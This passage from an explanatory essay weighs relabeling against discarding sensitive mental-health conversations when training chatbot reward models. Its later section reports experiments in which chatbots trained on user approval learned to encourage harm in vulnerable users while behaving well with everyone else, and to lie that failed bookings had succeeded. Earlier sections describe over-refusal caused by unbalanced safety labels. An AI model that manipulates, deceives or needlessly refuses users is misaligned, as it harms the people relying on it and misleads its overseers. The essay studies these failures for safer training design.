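Keeping data for a shorter time is another safeguard. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short notes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI limits them to serious risks such as suicide and violence, and keeps them only for a limited time. A developer could put a similar time limit on relabeled conversations, but could not replace them with summaries, because a reward model has to learn from the user's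 actual words.

### Invented users and real ones

A developer could avoid the privacy problem by inventing the conversations. Writers or language models can write enough messages about delusions for training, including kinds that rarely appear in real traffic. The risk is that the invented people will express their distress more clearly than real users do.

*Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) uses 38 seven-turn scripts covering nine conditions, including psychosis, dementia and bereavement. The emotional weight of each script increases steadily, which allows like-for-like comparison of chatbots. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes real conversations as less orderly, with people disclosing distress bit by bit while asking about work, study or personal matters. It cites a survey of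 2,028 people in the UK, a third of whom had used AI assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation. People use the same general-purpose assistants for these purposes as for everyday tasks.

A real user might mention the aircraft once, between two questions about a spreadsheet, and return to the subject a week later. A reward model trained only on scripted conversations may learn to recognize a steady build-up but miss a passing remark like this.

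Some methods use text written by real people without using private chats. The psychotherapy study took 2,979 posts from mental-health forums on Reddit, had a language model reply to a large share of them, and had GPT-5 rank the replies while playing patients based on the survey participants. The posts sound real, but people wrote them to strangers on a forum, and a single post does not follow an hour of earlier agreement, as a message in a private chat can.

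A developer could also pay people for their consent. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave 53 Americans who had turned to AI in a mental-health crisis a $50 gift card each for a written account that took about 45 minutes on average. At that rate, 500 accounts would cost $25,000, close to the price of the clinicians' check. But volunteers are not a random sample. The participants in this study were mostly young, lower-income, female and white, and someone who still believes in the aircraft is unlikely to answer an advertisement about mental-health crises.

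### Being treated as a patient

The drawbacks described so far affect the developer or the people whose conversations it keeps, but others affect everyone who uses the finished chatbot. OpenAI's 2024 experiment showed that unbalanced safety labels can make a chatbot refuse harmless requests, and at ChatGPT's scale even a rare mistake of this kind affects many people. About 1.2 million people a week, or 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and may need a careful reply. If the chatbot wrongly treated 0.15% of the remaining users as suicidal, about as many would receive a crisis reply they did not need.

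A crisis reply can also fail the people it is meant for. Many of the people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed had turned to AI because they could not reach a professional or were afraid of burdening someone. Advice to see a professional may not help someone who has already been unable to reach one. One respondent was frustrated at being told repeatedly to call a helpline. The researchers also cite evidence that helplines reduce immediate risk for callers, but that few people call when a number appears unconnected to what they were doing.

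*Beyond Simulations* (2026), which combines published safety tests with an audit of real mental-health conversations, warns that fixed refusals, keyword rules and generic crisis scripts can fail when the risk is subtle or complex. It recommends specialized training and separate systems for detecting danger.

This is partly an argument for better labels. Ajmani and colleagues propose judging a reply by whether it leaves the user more prepared to take a positive step and less likely to take a harmful one. By that standard, reply B, which suggests calling a doctor or a trusted friend, would improve if it asked which friend the user might call and what to say. If a rubric gave the same points for printing a phone number, the chatbot would learn the script that people complain about. The survey took place in May and June 2025, before OpenAI's October update, so it does not show how people experience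 the newer models.

### How much warmth is lost

Some users may also miss the old chatbot. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which assesses successive GPT models, describes an earlier study of Replika, a companion app. About 37% of users in that study described their Replika as a partner. When an update abruptly changed its behavior, users reported feelings of loss and betrayal. Most ChatGPT users are probably less attached to it, but those who rely on it heavily are among the people whose conversations a developer would relabel.

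The psychotherapy study measured the conflict between warmth and safety. Of its 335 survey participants, 62.7% rated empathy as their highest priority. Training on empathy alone produced a chatbot that won 93.6% of its comparisons with other models on empathy but only 47.8% on safety. When the researchers trained for both, it won 77.6% on empathy and 62.6% on safety. GPT-5 judged these comparisons while playing patients, so the results are a rough guide to what real patients would feel. Still, they suggest that a safer label would reduce a chatbot's warmth somewhat but preserve most of it.

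Some of that loss may be good for the user. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm* is about warm replies that encourage people to rely on a chatbot instead of human help. It argues that tests of single replies cannot detect this danger. Warmth can also be separated from agreement. In the experiments on personal advice, a warmer style did not change how strongly people felt they were right, so a developer can penalize agreement with a delusion without penalizing warmth.

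OpenAI has published one result on whether ordinary users notice extra caution. In internal tests of everyday chats, it found no meaningful preference between replies written with and without its safety summaries. On difficult test conversations spread over several chats, the summaries raised GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe replies by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that relabeling has no downsides. The summaries add information to a live conversation, while relabeling changes the reward used to train the chatbot. OpenAI also designed the summaries for rare, serious cases, so the two versions may hardly have differed in everyday chats. The people most likely to object are those whom a system wrongly flags, and they would barely affect an average over ordinary conversations. OpenAI's summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for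 factual accuracy, so some evidently contained errors.

### The case for throwing the conversations away

Discarding looks better given these drawbacks of relabeling. Once a detector has found the sensitive conversations, removing them takes almost no further work or money. No clinician has to read about anyone's illness, and nobody at the company has to decide whether a voice heard in prayer is a symptom, or defend that decision to believers and psychiatrists.

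A wrong label can also do more damage than a missing one. In OpenAI's 2024 experiment, unbalanced safety labels on only 1% of the reward data made a chatbot far too ready to refuse. If clinicians barely agree on which reply is better, a developer could reasonably decide that no label is worth adding and rely instead on a separate safety reward, as Meta did for refusals.

The case for discarding is weak where it claims that discarding adds no standard. The reward model will still score replies to the aircraft user, and unless another reward covers such conversations, discarding leaves the standard for those scores to chance.

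### What the Skywork experiments support

Liu and colleagues compared keeping, discarding and reversing doubtful labels over eight rounds of data collection. With the original labels, their reward model ended with an average benchmark score of 72.2. Discarding the pairs that failed their checks raised the score to 79.0, and putting those pairs back with the labels reversed raised it to 83.0. Discarding alone produced nearly two-thirds of the total gain.

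The extra gain from reversing labels depended on human guidance. When the researchers repeated the process without it, discarding gave a score of 74.2 and reversing gave 74.5. In most earlier rounds, reversing had made the score slightly worse.

The benefit of relabeling probably depends on how accurately a reward model picks the labels to reverse. Human raters agreed with 92% of the reversals chosen by the two reward models developed through the guided process, but with only 57% and 61% of those chosen by two of the company's older reward models. Out of 100 reversed labels, 92% accuracy leaves 84 more right labels than wrong ones, while 57% accuracy leaves only 14 more. A developer with an inaccurate reward model therefore gains little by relabeling and may prefer to discard the conversations.

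These results come mostly from conversations that aren't sensitive. Requests for information and coding made up 73% of the labeled data, and advice-seeking made up 11%. The researchers classed only 6% of pairs as highly controversial. Their annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded a pair if they could not tell which reply was better. Skywork's success with relabeling therefore came from a process that discarded many of the cases most like the aircraft conversation.

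Language models also agreed less with the verified labels on subjective questions. Without human help, they matched the labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance and similar examples, those figures rose to 93% and 84%. A good judge can narrow the gap, but labels for sensitive conversations would probably still be among the least certain.

### When a chatbot learns from what the filter lets through

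*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied a case closer to the problem. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on approval from simulated users. In each round, another language model rated the chatbot's replies as the user would. The top sixteenth counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and training made the chatbot more likely to write replies like the approved ones.

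Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, it did so even when only 2% of users rewarded it, because the chatbot learned to recognize those users and behaved properly with everyone else.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini look for harmful replies before each round of training. In most versions they discarded the conversations it flagged. In one version they kept them and marked the replies as bad examples, which is a simple form of relabeling. No version was clearly best. Marking replies as bad had some advantages over discarding them, but these did not add to the benefit of a stricter filter. The settings differed in how much they resembled sensitive conversations:

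| Setting | What approval taught the chatbot | Is it sensitive? | What happened with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | To encourage drinking, theft or violence | Yes | The filter caught most harmful replies, but the chatbot learned harm from borderline ones |
| Political questions | To agree with extreme views | Yes, where the user holds the view strongly | Much the same as in therapy-style talk |
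| Advice on a risky choice | To leave out the dangers | Partly, since one topic was neglecting medication | The filter missed many harmful replies |
| Booking a ticket | To pretend that a failed booking had worked | No | The lies stopped, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking |

The therapy result is the most worrying for a developer who plans to discard only the worst conversations. Suppose a filter removes every reply that openly agrees with the user about the aircraft. The user may still give a thumbs-up to whichever remaining reply comes closest to agreeing, such as "only you know what you're experiencing." Rewarding that reply pushes the chatbot towards the replies the filter removed.

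Discarding by topic removes more than the filter Williams and colleagues tested, which removed harmful replies but left other therapy conversations and their user ratings in place. Removing every conversation about mental health would also remove the borderline replies, so their result is not direct evidence against discarding by topic.

Two other findings count against it, though. Harmful habits sometimes spread between settings. For example, a chatbot trained only on risky choices also learned to lie about bookings. Ordinary conversations could therefore teach a habit that shows up in sensitive ones. The chatbot also used cues that no topic filter would look for to identify the users who would reward harm. In one test, the only clue was that these users liked red and the others liked blue.

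The researchers also tested whether other safety training would fill the gap. They mixed in general safety data, up to three-quarters of the total, but it did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. This data was not about therapy, so the experiment shows only that general safety training is a poor substitute for a reward that covers the same conversations.

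All the users were simulated, and the therapy topics included gambling and smoking but not delusions. The researchers found similar behavior in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, still small by current standards. OpenAI's April 2025 update and the thumbs ratings of Claude conversations both involved real users and make the basic worry more credible, but neither shows how discarding compares with relabeling.

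The closest later evidence on relabeling alone comes from the 2026 counseling experiment with evolving penalties, where retraining the reward model on corrected comparisons helped much less than penalizing bad habits during training. Relabeling stored conversations may therefore be little better than discarding them if the developer never scores the chatbot's new replies.

A developer who discards sensitive conversations still has to find out whether the remaining data rewards reply B more than reply A. That requires sensitive messages, replies of both kinds and clinicians' judgments of those replies. With 500 replies and three clinicians for each, the test would cost $22,500 under the earlier assumptions, only $500 less than using an AI judge to relabel all 10,000 replies with the same amount of checking. Discarding would still protect privacy better, because the 500 conversations could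 come from volunteers or scripts. But the clinicians would have to decide which replies were better, so the developer would face the dispute over standards that discarding was supposed to avoid.
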